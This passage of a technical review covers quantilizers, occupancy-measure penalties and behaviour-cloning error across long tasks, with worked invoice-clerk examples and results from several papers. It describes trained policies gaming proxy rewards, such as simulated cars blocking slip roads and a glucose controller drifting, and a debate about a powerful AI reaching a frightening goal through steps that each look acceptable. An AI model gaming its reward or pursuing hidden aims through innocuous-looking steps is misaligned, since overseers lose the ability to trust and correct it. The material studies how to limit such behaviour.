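In a two-step version of the fraud example, clerks take each of two shortcuts 10% of the time, so they take both in 1% of cases and only the first in 9%. Suppose the utility estimate ranks taking both highest and taking only the first next, so that these two plans make up the best tenth. An agent that samples from that tenth always takes the first shortcut and takes the second 10% of the time, the same rate as the clerks. It therefore takes both 10% of the time, ten times as often as the clerks. An agent that quantilizes each action separately takes both every time, 100 times as often as the clerks.

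In the comments, Charlie Steiner raised the familiar problem that a quantilizer's plan can be very improbable as a whole even if each action in it is fairly probable. Steiner accepted that a true factorization of the space of plans would avoid this, but suspected that exact factorizations are rare, so the problem would return in another form. Gillen agreed that the final distribution over plans might be hard to factorize, but replied that the base distribution should be easy to factorize approximately in many ways. He hoped to prove that some approximations leave q unchanged or nearly so, but had not yet worked on this.

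An exact split always exists, because any distribution over sequences can be written as a chain of conditional probabilities, but it is hard to compute for long runs. To find the right probability for the first action, the agent has to know what share of the best tenth of plans begins with that action, which depends on every way the run could continue. With two options at each step, there are four plans to compare over two steps and about 10⁹⁰ over 300 steps.

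Gillen's fallback was rejection sampling. The agent draws plans from an approximate distribution and discards some at random, so that the plans it keeps follow the correct distribution. This works only for plans that the agent imagines, since it cannot discard a payment it has already sent. Rejection sampling can also be very slow on long tasks. If the approximation can give an action only 0.9 times its correct probability at each step, it can make a 100-step plan too unlikely by a factor of (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000. The agent would then have to draw about 38,000 plans for each one it kept.

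## The view that whole runs or visited states should be limited instead

The factor of (1/q)^T appears because the quantilizer selects again at every decision. A designer can avoid it by having the agent select once, before the task begins, from complete ways of doing the job. The limit of 1/q then covers the whole task, however many decisions it involves. But one selection improves a long task very little, so some researchers have proposed limiting how often the agent visits each state instead.

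### One choice for the whole run

In *whole-run quantilization* the agent chooses a complete plan, which fixes an action for every state that could come up at each step. Clerks who email the supplier 45% of the time at a given point behave as if they drew plans at random from a large pool, 45% of which call for emailing the supplier at that point. The agent ranks the plans in this pool by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, draws one of those at random and follows it to the end of the run.

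Write p(m) for the share of plan m in the clerks' pool and Q(m) for the quantilizer's probability of drawing it. The one-decision result gives Q(m) ≤ p(m)/q. A run's total probability is its probability under each plan, weighted by how likely that plan is, so

P(run under quantilizer) = Σ Q(m) × P(run | m) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(m) × P(run | m) = (1/q) × P(run under clerks).

The bound does not depend on T, and the cost can depend on anything that happens in the run. In the fraud example, clerks take all ten shortcuts once in ten billion emails. A whole-run 0.1-quantilizer takes them all at most once in a billion, whereas the per-action version takes them all every time. In the insolvency example, clerks bankrupt the firm in about 0.04% of months. The whole-run quantilizer bankrupts it in at most 0.4%, compared with 72% for per-action selection.

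Carey built the quantilizers in his experiments more simply, by ranking the recorded runs by score and cloning only the best ones. This can break the bound when chance affects the result. Suppose the bank's website fails in one month out of ten. Without a failure, clerks always finish on time. After a failure, they finish on time only if they skip the checks, which they do one time in 100. Clerks therefore finish on time in 90.1% of months. An assistant cloned from those months skips the checks after every failure, because every recorded success after a failure involved skipping them. It skips them in 10% of months and the clerks in 0.1%, a ratio of 100, although 1/q is only 1.11. Ranking plans by their average result avoids the problem, because plans that skip the checks after a failure make up 1% of the pool and their share rises only to 1.11%.

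Cloning the best runs also discards most of the data. The best tenth of Carey's 380 pinball runs is 38 runs. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward, and the score rewarded leaning forward. Carey had 3,835 human runs for this task, and only the quantilizer with q = 0.01, trained on roughly the best 38, clearly beat plain imitation. In Mountain Car, with 901 runs, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximize the score, although no theorem guaranteed this.

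### What a single choice costs

Suppose a task has 100 independent rounds, and the clerks' payoff in each round follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The total payoff then has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. The best tenth of a bell curve averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so an agent that picks from the best tenth of whole runs gains about 17.5 over the clerks' average total. An agent that picks from the best tenth in every round gains about 1.75 each time, or 175 in total.

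| Horizon T | Best tenth of whole runs | Best tenth at every step | Every step, with q close enough to 1 to keep the run within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 17.5 | 175 | 5.5 |
| 300 | 30.4 | 526 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 55.5 | 1,755 | 7.2 |

The gain from a single choice grows with the square root of T because good and bad luck largely cancel over a long run. Hardly any clerk has a month in which every decision goes unusually well, so decisions in the best tenth of months are, on average, only a little better than usual.

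A single choice among whole runs still beats cautious selection at every step, although both make any run at most ten times as likely as it is under the clerks. At T = 100, the cautious agent excludes the worst 2.3% of actions at each step, which leaves the roughly 10% of the clerks' runs that contain none of these actions. Whole-run selection also keeps a tenth of the runs, but it keeps those with the highest totals.

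Keeping the best tenth of runs applies log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of selection, whether a run has one decision or 300. One critic has used this count to dismiss quantilizers altogether, arguing that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output, and that limiting an optimizer's output is already an unsatisfactory safety measure. The comparison assumes a base distribution over all strategies a computer could encode, where a short program might do something very powerful. When the base distribution is the behaviour of clerks, 3.3 bits only select one kind of clerk's month over another. The objection is stronger when q is tiny, because 40 bits of selection could find a plan that clerks would follow once in a trillion months.

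A designer who cannot rank the whole pool can draw ten plans, try each in a simulator and follow the best. This makes no plan more than ten times as likely, and the average gain is about 1.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 from ranking the whole pool. But the simulator has to predict results to the end of the run, including how suppliers and the bank will respond.

### Limiting how often each state comes up

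Selecting at every round is safe when penalties add up across rounds and the rounds do not affect one another. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) extends that case to tasks in which actions change later states. The designer knows the possible states, how each action leads from one to another, and the reward for each. Every state also has a hidden, non-negative penalty, and the designer knows only that the clerks' average penalty is at most 1.

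Let Z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s. A *quantilal* policy is the agent's best choice in a game against an adversary who sees the policy and then sets the penalties.

1. The agent's score is its average reward minus η times its average penalty. The number η sets how much weight the penalty gets.
2. The adversary has a budget, because the clerks' average penalty cannot exceed 1. Each unit of penalty on state s uses up Z_clerks(s) of the budget and costs the agent Z_agent(s).
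3. The adversary does the most damage by spending the whole budget on the state where Z_agent(s)/Z_clerks(s) is largest. The penalty there is 1/Z_clerks(s), and the agent's average penalty equals the ratio.

The agent therefore maximizes

average reward − η × the largest value of Z_agent(s)/Z_clerks(s).

The ratio is infinite for any state the agent visits and the clerks never do, so the agent avoids such states. If the agent could divide its time among states freely, the best policy would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. But the agent has to move between states by the task's rules, so the best policy generally has no simple description as a top fraction of states.

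For example, suppose an assistant has three states. In A its last check was done, in B it has skipped one check, and in C it has skipped two in a row. From A or B it can do the next check, which takes it to A, or skip it, which moves it from A to B or from B to C. From C, a supervisor always returns it to A. Skipping saves time, so the rewards are 0 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C. Clerks skip one check in ten in both A and B. The table gives long-run averages with η = 0.05.

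| Policy | Time in A, B and C | Average reward | Largest ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 90.1%, 9.0%, 0.9% | 0.11 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Always skip in A, never in B | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.50 | 5.6 | 0.22 |
| Always skip in A, one time in ten in B | 47.6%, 47.6%, 4.8% | 0.57 | 5.3 | 0.31 |
| Always skip | 33.3% each | 1.00 | 37 | −0.85 |

For any η between about 0.014 and 0.108, the best policy always skips in A and skips at the clerks' rate in B. A per-action 0.1-quantilizer that favours skipping would skip every time, and would be in state C 37 times as often as the clerks. Under the quantilal policy, any hidden penalty on the three states averages at most 5.3 times what the clerks incur, however long the task goes on. This policy has to randomise in B, whereas an ordinary maximizer in a task like this never needs to.

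Kosoy proves that some quantilal policy depends only on the current state and the step number. If each step counts for a fixed proportion less than the one before, the policy needs only the current state. A linear program finds an exact solution in polynomial time. Its variables are the shares of time spent in each state taking each action, and its constraints make the time in every state match the arrivals from other states and exclude states that the clerks never reach. With 1,000 states and five actions, it has about 5,000 variables, far fewer than the number of possible plans over 300 steps.

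These results assume a finite list of states, known dynamics and a penalty that adds up over the states visited. The last assumption matters most for rare disasters. In a month of 300 steps, clerks in the example skip about 30 checks, and the quantilal policy skips about 157. If an auditor closes the firm after 100 skipped checks, the quantilal policy will almost always cause a closure, while clerks almost never will. The designer can fix this by making the number of skipped checks part of the state. Clerks very rarely reach a count of 100, so the ratio limit then limits how often the policy can reach it. But the list of states becomes a couple of hundred times longer, and the designer has to know in advance that the count matters.

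The calculation also requires knowing how much of their time the clerks actually spend in each state, which is hard to find out when the designer has only a learned copy of them. Since exact office states rarely recur, the designer would have to group similar ones, and the limit would not control what the agent does within a group.

### Choosing at random among high-scoring states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a quantilising agent that has no human reference policy. The agent observes a reward in each state, but in some states the reward is false. A robot might get the maximum reward for standing in a shower that short-circuits its sensor. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

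If at most k of N states have false rewards, the agent does best with δ = 1 − √(k/N). Its average true reward is then at most 1 − (1 − √(k/N))² below the best possible, or about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 when 0.1% of states have false rewards. This result requires that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that states with high true rewards are common.

In most tasks an agent cannot earn rewards by standing still, and choosing at random among high-scoring policies instead may not help. Everitt and colleagues point out that there may be many ways of reaching one wrongly scored state, so the high-scoring policies could all be different routes to it. Their more general agent therefore samples among policies that earn their rewards in separate sets of states. They consider it impractical because it has to estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state. In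 whole-run quantilization with clerks as the base, the top tenth of runs could also all lead to one wrongly scored state, but the agent would go there at most ten times as often as the clerks do.

The researchers tested the simple agent on a grid with one false tile, which gave a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and goal tiles worth 0.9. With four goal tiles, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent averaged a true reward of 0.009 after a million steps, because it settled on the false tile. The quantilising agent averaged 0.77 with a threshold of δ = 0.8. With only one goal tile, it averaged 0.05 at the same threshold and 0.38 at δ = 0.2. Results varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that picks a tile and stays on it.

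### Penalising the shift in visited states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the hard limit on visits with a training penalty that compares the *occupancy measures* of the agent and a trusted base policy. An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The designer's proxy reward has correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits, but elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as cars behave like human drivers. When trained on speed alone, the automated cars block the motorway's slip roads, so traffic on the motorway goes faster but the cars waiting to join never get on.

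The penalty uses the χ² divergence, which is the average over the agent's own visits of the likelihood ratio minus one. If the agent's visits are on average twice as likely under the agent as under the base policy, χ² is 1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where each gain is the agent's improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. For r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the term under the root comes to 0.6. An agent that improves the proxy by 1 standard deviation must then improve the true reward by at least 0.5. An improvement of less than 0.6 in the proxy guarantees nothing.

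Kosoy's limit applies to the largest ratio, while a limit on χ² applies to the average ratio. In the three-state example, the quantilal policy's largest ratio is 5.3 and its average ratio is 3.0. A limit on the average is looser, so Laidlaw and colleagues need the correlation to make it useful, whereas Kosoy's result covers any additive penalty.

They also prove that almost no penalty on changes in the action probabilities can give such a guarantee in general, since a small change of action in one state can make a bad state much more likely later. For example, in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. The trained policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

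The researchers trained policies in a pandemic simulator, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, the traffic and glucose simulators, and a chatbot task. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher (or less negative) is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | χ² penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
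|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.16 | 16.9 | same as for actions | not tested |

Penalising actions prevented disasters in every task, but did not improve on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Penalising occupancy improved on the base policy in all four tasks where the two penalties differ. The difference between the methods was small in the traffic task, and in the pandemic task penalising occupancy closed only about a tenth of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. The two penalties are the same in the chatbot task because the researchers treat a whole reply as one action, but they expect the penalties to differ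 once developers train language-model agents over long conversations or with tools.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that designers cannot in practice use the true reward to choose the weight, because they do not know the true reward. They instead train policies against the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy. As in Kosoy's game, the imagined adversary can set the reward as low as it likes in a state the reference policy never visits. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and competitive true rewards.

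Liu and colleagues also found a practical weakness in occupancy penalties. The ratio of visits can't be calculated directly in a large task, so a second network, the discriminator, estimates it by learning to distinguish the agent's states from the reference policy's. In the original method the discriminator got too little training, and the agent still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Training the discriminator more greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose tasks it flagged no such states, but the researchers caution that it may have missed rare ones. Their bound on its estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data.

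Staying near a reference policy also rules out good behaviour that is unlike the reference. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in four small grid tasks, with ten training runs per task. In each run, they compared a safe reference policy, a policy that exploited the faulty reward and a policy trained on the true reward. They checked whether any weight on the penalty for departing from the reference would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. With a χ² penalty and mostly deterministic policies, such a weight existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs, depending on the task. With a softer way of turning learned values into actions, the figures were 0%, 100%, 0% and 0%. In the tasks with low figures, a weight strong enough to rule out cheating usually also ruled out the best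 honest policy.

The test covers only three fixed policies, so a moderate weight might have produced a policy between the reference and the best one. The result limits how much improvement a designer can expect, but it does not contradict Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee against doing worse than the base policy.

### Short intervals that a person judges

Kosoy has also proposed a compromise between choosing once per run and choosing at every action. The assistant divides its work into short intervals and quantilizes over ways of spending each one, with the user's behaviour as the base distribution. It ranks them by the probability of eventual success that the user would assign at the end of the interval. If the user's behaviour would corrupt this judgement with probability ε, the assistant's behaviour would corrupt it with probability at most ε/q.

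In chess, for example, the assistant would look for a few moves leading to a position that the user considers good but would need luck to reach alone. Repeating this throughout a game should produce much stronger play than the user's. Kosoy accepts that this play would still be weaker than unrestricted play, and so might not compete with an AI without these limits.

A critic objected that choosing repeatedly gives much worse safety bounds than choosing once over the whole game. Suppose a powerful AI strongly prefers an outcome that people would find frightening, such as turning off the stars. It would rate every short stretch of action by how well it served that outcome. Since it can judge consequences better than people can, it would probably bring the outcome about through steps that each look acceptable.

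Kosoy replied that the critic had misunderstood the proposal. In each interval the assistant aims only for the user's evaluation at the end of that interval, rather than setting a long-term goal and finding a path to it in small, human-looking steps. The critic accepted this but remarked that the proposal relies heavily on those evaluations.

The reply removes one reason why the choices would all push in the same harmful direction, but the factors still multiply. If the ten decisions in the fraud example form two intervals of five, a clerk takes all five shortcuts in an interval once in 100,000 times. A 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000 times, and in both intervals at most once in 100 million. This limit is ten times the limit for a single choice over all ten decisions, but far below the per-action result.

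The risk of corrupted judgements grows more slowly, because the chances add up instead of multiplying. Over N intervals, the chance of at least one corrupted judgement is at most Nε/q, which is 0.03% for 30 intervals with ε of one in a million and q = 0.1. This bound holds only if ε is that small from every state in which an interval begins, including states produced by the assistant's earlier work. For example, a clerk who takes over a supplier file that already contains a fraudster's bank details may do everything properly from then on and still wrongly judge that the month is going well. From that starting point, ε could be close to 1.

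## Do imitators of real people meet the conditions of the good bounds?

Every bound on the quantilizer so far is relative to the clerks' true behaviour, but a designer has only a learned copy of it. The most reassuring result about such copies is Foster and colleagues' theorem that cloning with log loss need not get worse as runs get longer. The theorem assumes that the set of policies being searched contains the human's own, and it is useful only if an imitator can reproduce the human's actions exactly. Both conditions are hard to meet with real people, who act on information that no recording holds, make continuous movements such as steering and reaching, and remember what happened earlier. Researchers have also tested models of people directly, by running them on their own output and comparing the results with human behaviour.

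### Can the model represent the person?

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the *easy* regime, the expert's own policy is among those available to the imitator. In the *Goldilocks* regime, no available policy matches the expert, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the imitator reaches. In the *hard* regime, no available policy matches the expert, and the imitator reaches states the expert never visits. The table gives the extra cost of plain cloning with unlimited recordings. C is the largest ratio between how often the imitator and the expert visit a state, and µ is recoverability.

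| Regime | Extra cost of cloning | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Falls to zero | More recordings and a flexible enough model |
| Goldilocks | At most TCµε or T²ε, whichever is smaller | A simulator as well as the recordings |
| Hard | Up to T²ε | An expert who labels the imitator's own states |

Clerks make occasional mistakes, so over enough months they will produce most kinds of muddle. This suggests that imitating them falls in the Goldilocks regime, which Spencer and colleagues suspect captures much of the difficulty in real tasks. But the bound for that regime is lower than T²ε only if Cµ is smaller than T. In the earlier example of a state that clerks rarely visit, C was 1,000, so over 300 decisions the bound is no better than in the hard regime, even with µ = 1.

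ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) is a method proposed for the Goldilocks regime. It runs the imitator in a simulator, measures how far the imitator's states have shifted from the recorded ones, and adjusts the training loss to compensate. One natural adjustment would make an example from that rare state count 1,000 times as much as before. With the right adjustment, the extra cost is again proportional to T and nobody has to question the clerks again, but the developer needs a faithful simulator of the firm's software, its suppliers and its bank.

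When no available policy matches the clerks, minimising log loss can also select the wrong one. Suppose training can produce only two policies for the invoice task. Policy A copies the clerks perfectly, except in the one month in 1,000 when the company changes currency. In that month it gives the clerk's action a probability of 1% at every step. Policy B gives the clerk's action a probability of 99.6% at every step of every month.

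Over 300 decisions, A's average log loss is 0.001 × 300 × 4.6, or about 1.4 per month, and B's is 300 × 0.004, or 1.2. Training therefore selects B, however many months the developer records. Yet A goes wrong in only 0.1% of months, while B makes at least one error in 70% of them. Training would also select B for a task of 30 decisions, where B would go wrong in 11% of runs. B's failure rate grows with the length of the task, while A's stays at 0.1%.

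Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. If the best available policy is within a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the expert over whole runs, minimising log loss can select one whose squared distance is of order ε²T, capped at a constant. A policy that gives zero probability to a single recorded action has infinite log loss, so training rules it out even if it is right everywhere else.

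Smoothing the loss, together with a form of cross-validation, guarantees that the squared distance is at most about T times the best achievable, ignoring logarithmic factors. Smoothing requires the expert's own probability for each action, which a developer can get when the expert is another model but not when the expert is a person. In the worst case, no method that adds up a loss for each step can do better than a factor of order T, even if it uses the losses from interactive learning. A method that compares whole runs can remove the factor, but it requires solving a nested optimisation that is impractical for large models. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, every efficient algorithm for one simple family of language models must leave a factor that grows with T.

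Log loss avoids these worst cases if some available policy makes no human run drastically less likely than it is among humans, as measured by the χ² divergence. Policy A falls far short of this condition, because a currency month is about 10⁶⁰⁰ times as likely under the clerks as under Policy A. A policy that was only hesitant in currency months would meet it. So a model that gives some probability to everything a clerk might do is a safer imitator than one that is nearly always right but occasionally certain of the wrong thing.

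*To Distill or Decide?* provides the experimental evidence that misspecification matters more than a shortage of data. The researchers trained an expert network to control a simulated walker, dog and humanoid using the simulator's full internal state. They then cloned it into a student that saw only the last three observations, so the student often lacked information the expert had used. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, with five training runs for each setting, and divided out the effects of total reward and the student's average prediction error. What remained still rose strongly with the horizon for cloning, and less strongly for DAgger.

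Foster and colleagues had found that the horizon had little effect on similar tasks when student and expert had the same design and the same inputs. The researchers conclude that misspecification is a likelier source of the growth than sampling error. They base this on a comparison of two studies with different tasks and training details. Hiding more and more of the state from the same student would test the conclusion more directly.

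Their theory also shows when errors from hidden information accumulate. Suppose that at each step a sensor gives an unreliable reading with probability δ. If the world changes in a fixed, predictable way, earlier readings soon reveal the true state, and a student that uses the whole history loses only an amount of order δ over the run. If the state changes at random, earlier readings give no information about the current state, so the distance between the student's runs and the expert's can grow in proportion to δT even if the student keeps every past reading.

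In office work, an assistant can recover some hidden information but not all of it. If it missed a supplier's change of address, it can infer the change from later letters, but a phone call about a particular invoice leaves no such trace. If such calls settle one decision in a hundred, the assistant lacks the deciding fact about three times in a 300-decision month. Transcribing the calls would help more than using a larger model.

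### Clicks and steering angles

Cloning avoids a penalty for long runs by making the imitator's whole run identical to the human's with high probability. This is impossible with continuous actions such as steering angles, because the imitator is slightly off at almost every step. Essentially every run then counts as different under Hellinger distance, and the bound does not rule out the worst possible performance.

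Small differences can do harm even if the system is *stable*, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the imitator's own corrections can destabilise such a system.

A simplified version of their argument needs only one number. Let x be a robot arm's sideways distance from its path, and let u be the correction that the controller applies. The arm obeys one of two laws, and the developer does not know which:

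- Law 1: next x = 0.5x + u
- Law 2: next x = −0.7x + u

With no correction, x shrinks towards zero under either law. An expert who knows that law 1 holds applies u = −0.5x, and an expert who knows that law 2 holds applies u = 0.7x. Each returns the arm to its path in one step. In the recordings the arm never leaves the path, so x and u are always zero and the two experts look the same. If training produces the rule u = 0.7x but the arm obeys law 1, every deviation becomes 1.2 times as large at each step, so a deviation of 0.01 mm reaches 91 mm after 50 steps.

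An imitator that never corrected anything would be safe in this example, so the actual proof uses a two-dimensional system in which such an imitator would match the recordings badly. Any rule that matches them well makes one of the two possible systems unstable. The error in use then exceeds the error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with T.

The result covers every method that learns from recordings alone, as long as the finished policy is smooth, responds only to the current state and has no randomness beyond noise whose distribution is the same in every state. If the system is unstable without control, no policy learned from recordings alone can avoid the exponential growth. Both results depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics.

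Policies outside those limits can do better. One experiment compared several controllers on a stable system built to be difficult. Ordinary cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, drifted less, and less still when it executed *chunks* of four or eight actions before observing the state again. Sending random commands, or none, gave larger errors at first but smaller ones in the end than any learned policy, because the system's own stability stopped them from accumulating.

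The robot arm shows why planning in chunks helps. If the imitator wrongly assumes law 2 and plans four actions at a time, it chooses a correction of 0.7x followed by three of zero, because under law 2 the first correction would return the arm to its path. Under law 1 the deviation goes from x to 1.2x, then to 0.6x, 0.3x and 0.15x. The effect of the wrong correction fades before the next one, so the deviation falls by 85% with each chunk.

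*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) proved that long enough action chunks prevent error from growing exponentially whenever the system is stable by itself. Such stability is common in robotics, because a fast low-level controller often keeps the arm close to the position the policy outputs. In a difficult simulated task, hanging a tool on a frame, policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded much more often when they executed slightly longer chunks.

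For systems that are unstable without control, they instead add random noise to the expert's movements during some demonstrations, as DART does. They prove that this can be enough without further expert labelling, because the noise pushes the system in the directions in which an imitator's errors would grow. On a simulated running robot, large enough noise worked as well as more elaborate methods that return to the expert repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than simple noise because its early policies moved too poorly to reach useful states.

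An invoice assistant mostly meets the condition of discrete actions, so this kind of exponential growth is more of a problem for robots and cars than for office software. Many designers of driving models now make the actions discrete too, by dividing a car's possible movements into a fixed list and training the model to pick the next item, as a language model picks the next word. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) reports that such models are more stable when they run freely than models that output continuous positions, although their errors still compound.

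### People act on what they remember

A policy that uses only the current state cannot copy a person whose actions depend on earlier ones. Someone fitting a leg to a table may line it up three times before pushing it in. A robot that uses only the latest two camera frames cannot tell the first attempt from the third, so it may keep lining up the leg indefinitely.

This offers another explanation of why chunks help robots. Executing several actions without looking again might reduce compounding error, as Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues argue, or it might just carry the robot past moments when it would need memory. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations by varying the *execution horizon*, the number of planned actions a robot carries out before it looks again.

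Their main task was to pick up a table leg in simulation and screw it into a table top. They recorded three kinds of expert.

1. A program whose actions depended only on the two latest frames.
2. The same program with human-like habits that depend on memory. It followed a hidden plan fixed at the start, sometimes waited up to 16 steps before going on, and repeated the alignment up to three times.
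3. A person operating the robot remotely.

The researchers trained diffusion policies on each set of recordings. Every policy saw two frames and planned 15 actions, and the researchers varied the execution horizon from 1 to 15. With the memoryless program as expert, success was highest when the robot looked again after every action, and it fell almost steadily as the horizon grew. With the person as expert, an intermediate horizon worked best. Adding memory to the program also made an intermediate horizon best. In three other simulated tasks, policies trained on the person and on a memoryless expert differed in the same way.

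If long execution horizons worked mainly by limiting compounding error, short ones should become best once that error is reduced in another way. Zeng and colleagues tried two ways of reducing it, the first of which was to use more demonstrations. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, the best execution horizon was 4, which suggests that compounding error matters when data are scarce. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the pattern changed little.

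Second, they ran three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections per round. This slightly favoured shorter horizons for the memoryless expert and made no noticeable difference for the expert with memory. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not the endless realigning, because they came from an expert with the same habits. Expert labels on the imitator's own states therefore do not solve the problem when the expert acts for reasons the imitator cannot see.

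Giving the policy a longer memory did work. With 200 human demonstrations and two frames of context, the best execution horizon was 6 actions. With 16 or 20 frames, it was 1 or 2. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with memory, the best long-context policies succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, against 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. The gain was small, but the long-context policies took a new observation after at most three actions, so they could react sooner to surprises. On two real robots, one tipping a single pill out of a bottle and the other sliding a paper slip into a small bag, going from two frames to eight cut the best execution horizon from 8 actions to 2, though each setting had only 20 trials.

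The two studies still disagree about one case. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found that longer chunks helped in the tool-hanging task even though their expert had no memory and the policy saw the full state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the training set was small enough for compounding error to dominate. They also point out that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time and that the training data left out its failures. Leaving out failures can make the remaining actions depend on earlier events, so that an expert without memory appears to have one. Cloning only the clerks' best months could have the same effect.

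The horizon-free theorem can still apply when the person being imitated has memory, because a developer can define the state as everything that has happened so far. A language model that reads the full transcript of a 300-step task can in principle represent a clerk who remembers all of it, but it cannot represent the clerk's memory of events outside the transcript.

A longer history also gives the model more chances to learn the wrong pattern. Spencer and colleagues' braking car learned to copy its own previous action, and robot builders have often kept contexts short for this reason. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that more data can overcome the problem. With 200 demonstrations from the program with memory, long-context policies still did poorly when they took a new observation after fewer than four actions, but with 1,000 demonstrations they outperformed all the other policies.

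### Letting a model of people run on its own output

Standard training uses *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each of a person's actions from that person's real history. When the model is used, it predicts from its own earlier outputs instead. *Flow-ERD* (2026), a paper on simulating traffic, describes the resulting drift as covariate shift.

Driving provides the most developed test. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition in which a model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and must then simulate up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians for eight seconds. The model produces their positions ten times a second, for 80 steps, and takes in its own earlier output at each step. The score estimates how probable the real drivers' speeds, distances, collisions and departures from the road are under the distribution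 of simulated ones. A collision count alone would not measure realism, since a model could keep it low by leaving every car parked.

*SceneDiffuser* (2024) tested the effect of feedback within a single model by keeping the simulation at eight seconds and varying how often the model planned again from its own output. Under the ordinary procedure, planning more often made the traffic significantly less realistic. Planning once for the whole eight seconds scored comparatively well, but the simulated cars could then not react to anything unexpected, which disqualifies the method from the competition. A procedure that takes less computation and reuses most of the previous plan significantly reduced the accumulation of error.

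Zhang, Karkus and colleagues tried to remove the drift by training on the model's own runs. Nobody can ask the recorded drivers what they would have done elsewhere, so the labels have to come from the recording. At each step the method follows whichever of the model's K most likely movements ends nearest the driver's recorded position. It then trains the model to choose the movement that leads back to the recorded path. If the model drove at random instead, the simulated car might go straight on where the real driver turned left, and returning to the recorded path would then be a bad label.

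After this training, a model with 7 million parameters outscored one from the same family with 102 million and took first place in the competition at the time. The larger model had far more capacity to represent human drivers, so limited capacity cannot fully explain the drift. In a separate route-planning task, the same training reduced collisions by 25.7% and off-road driving by 33.9%.

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) extended the test from 8 seconds to 60 for two learned models, SMART and TrafficBots, and for SUMO, a traffic simulator built from hand-written rules.

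| Simulator | Realism score over 8 seconds (0 to 1) | Collision rate over 60 seconds | Off-road rate over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART (learned) | 0.751 | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots (learned) | 0.699 | 25.07% | 15.26% |
| SUMO (rules) | 0.653 | 0.47% | 0.73% |

Both learned models look more human than SUMO over eight seconds. Over a minute, one collides about 50 times as often as SUMO, and the other collides slightly less often but leaves the road nearly three times as often. Liang interprets this as compounding error. The evidence is mixed because SMART's collision rate does not worsen in this way, although in one example its left-turning cars failed to give way after 50 seconds and several crashed. The columns also measure different things, so the table does not show when a model starts to go wrong. SUMO's rules make it safe by keeping cars on the road, but they do not make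 it lifelike.

It is hard to measure how human likeness changes over a long simulation. The Waymo data come from 20-second segments, so there is no human record of the same scene a minute later. *Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation* (2025), which simulates 30 seconds, introduces new measures because cars enter and leave during a long run, so the simulated cars no longer correspond one to one with the recorded ones. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) reports that methods not built for long runs often score better on driving behaviour because they never add new cars to the scene, so the choice of measure can reward the wrong models.

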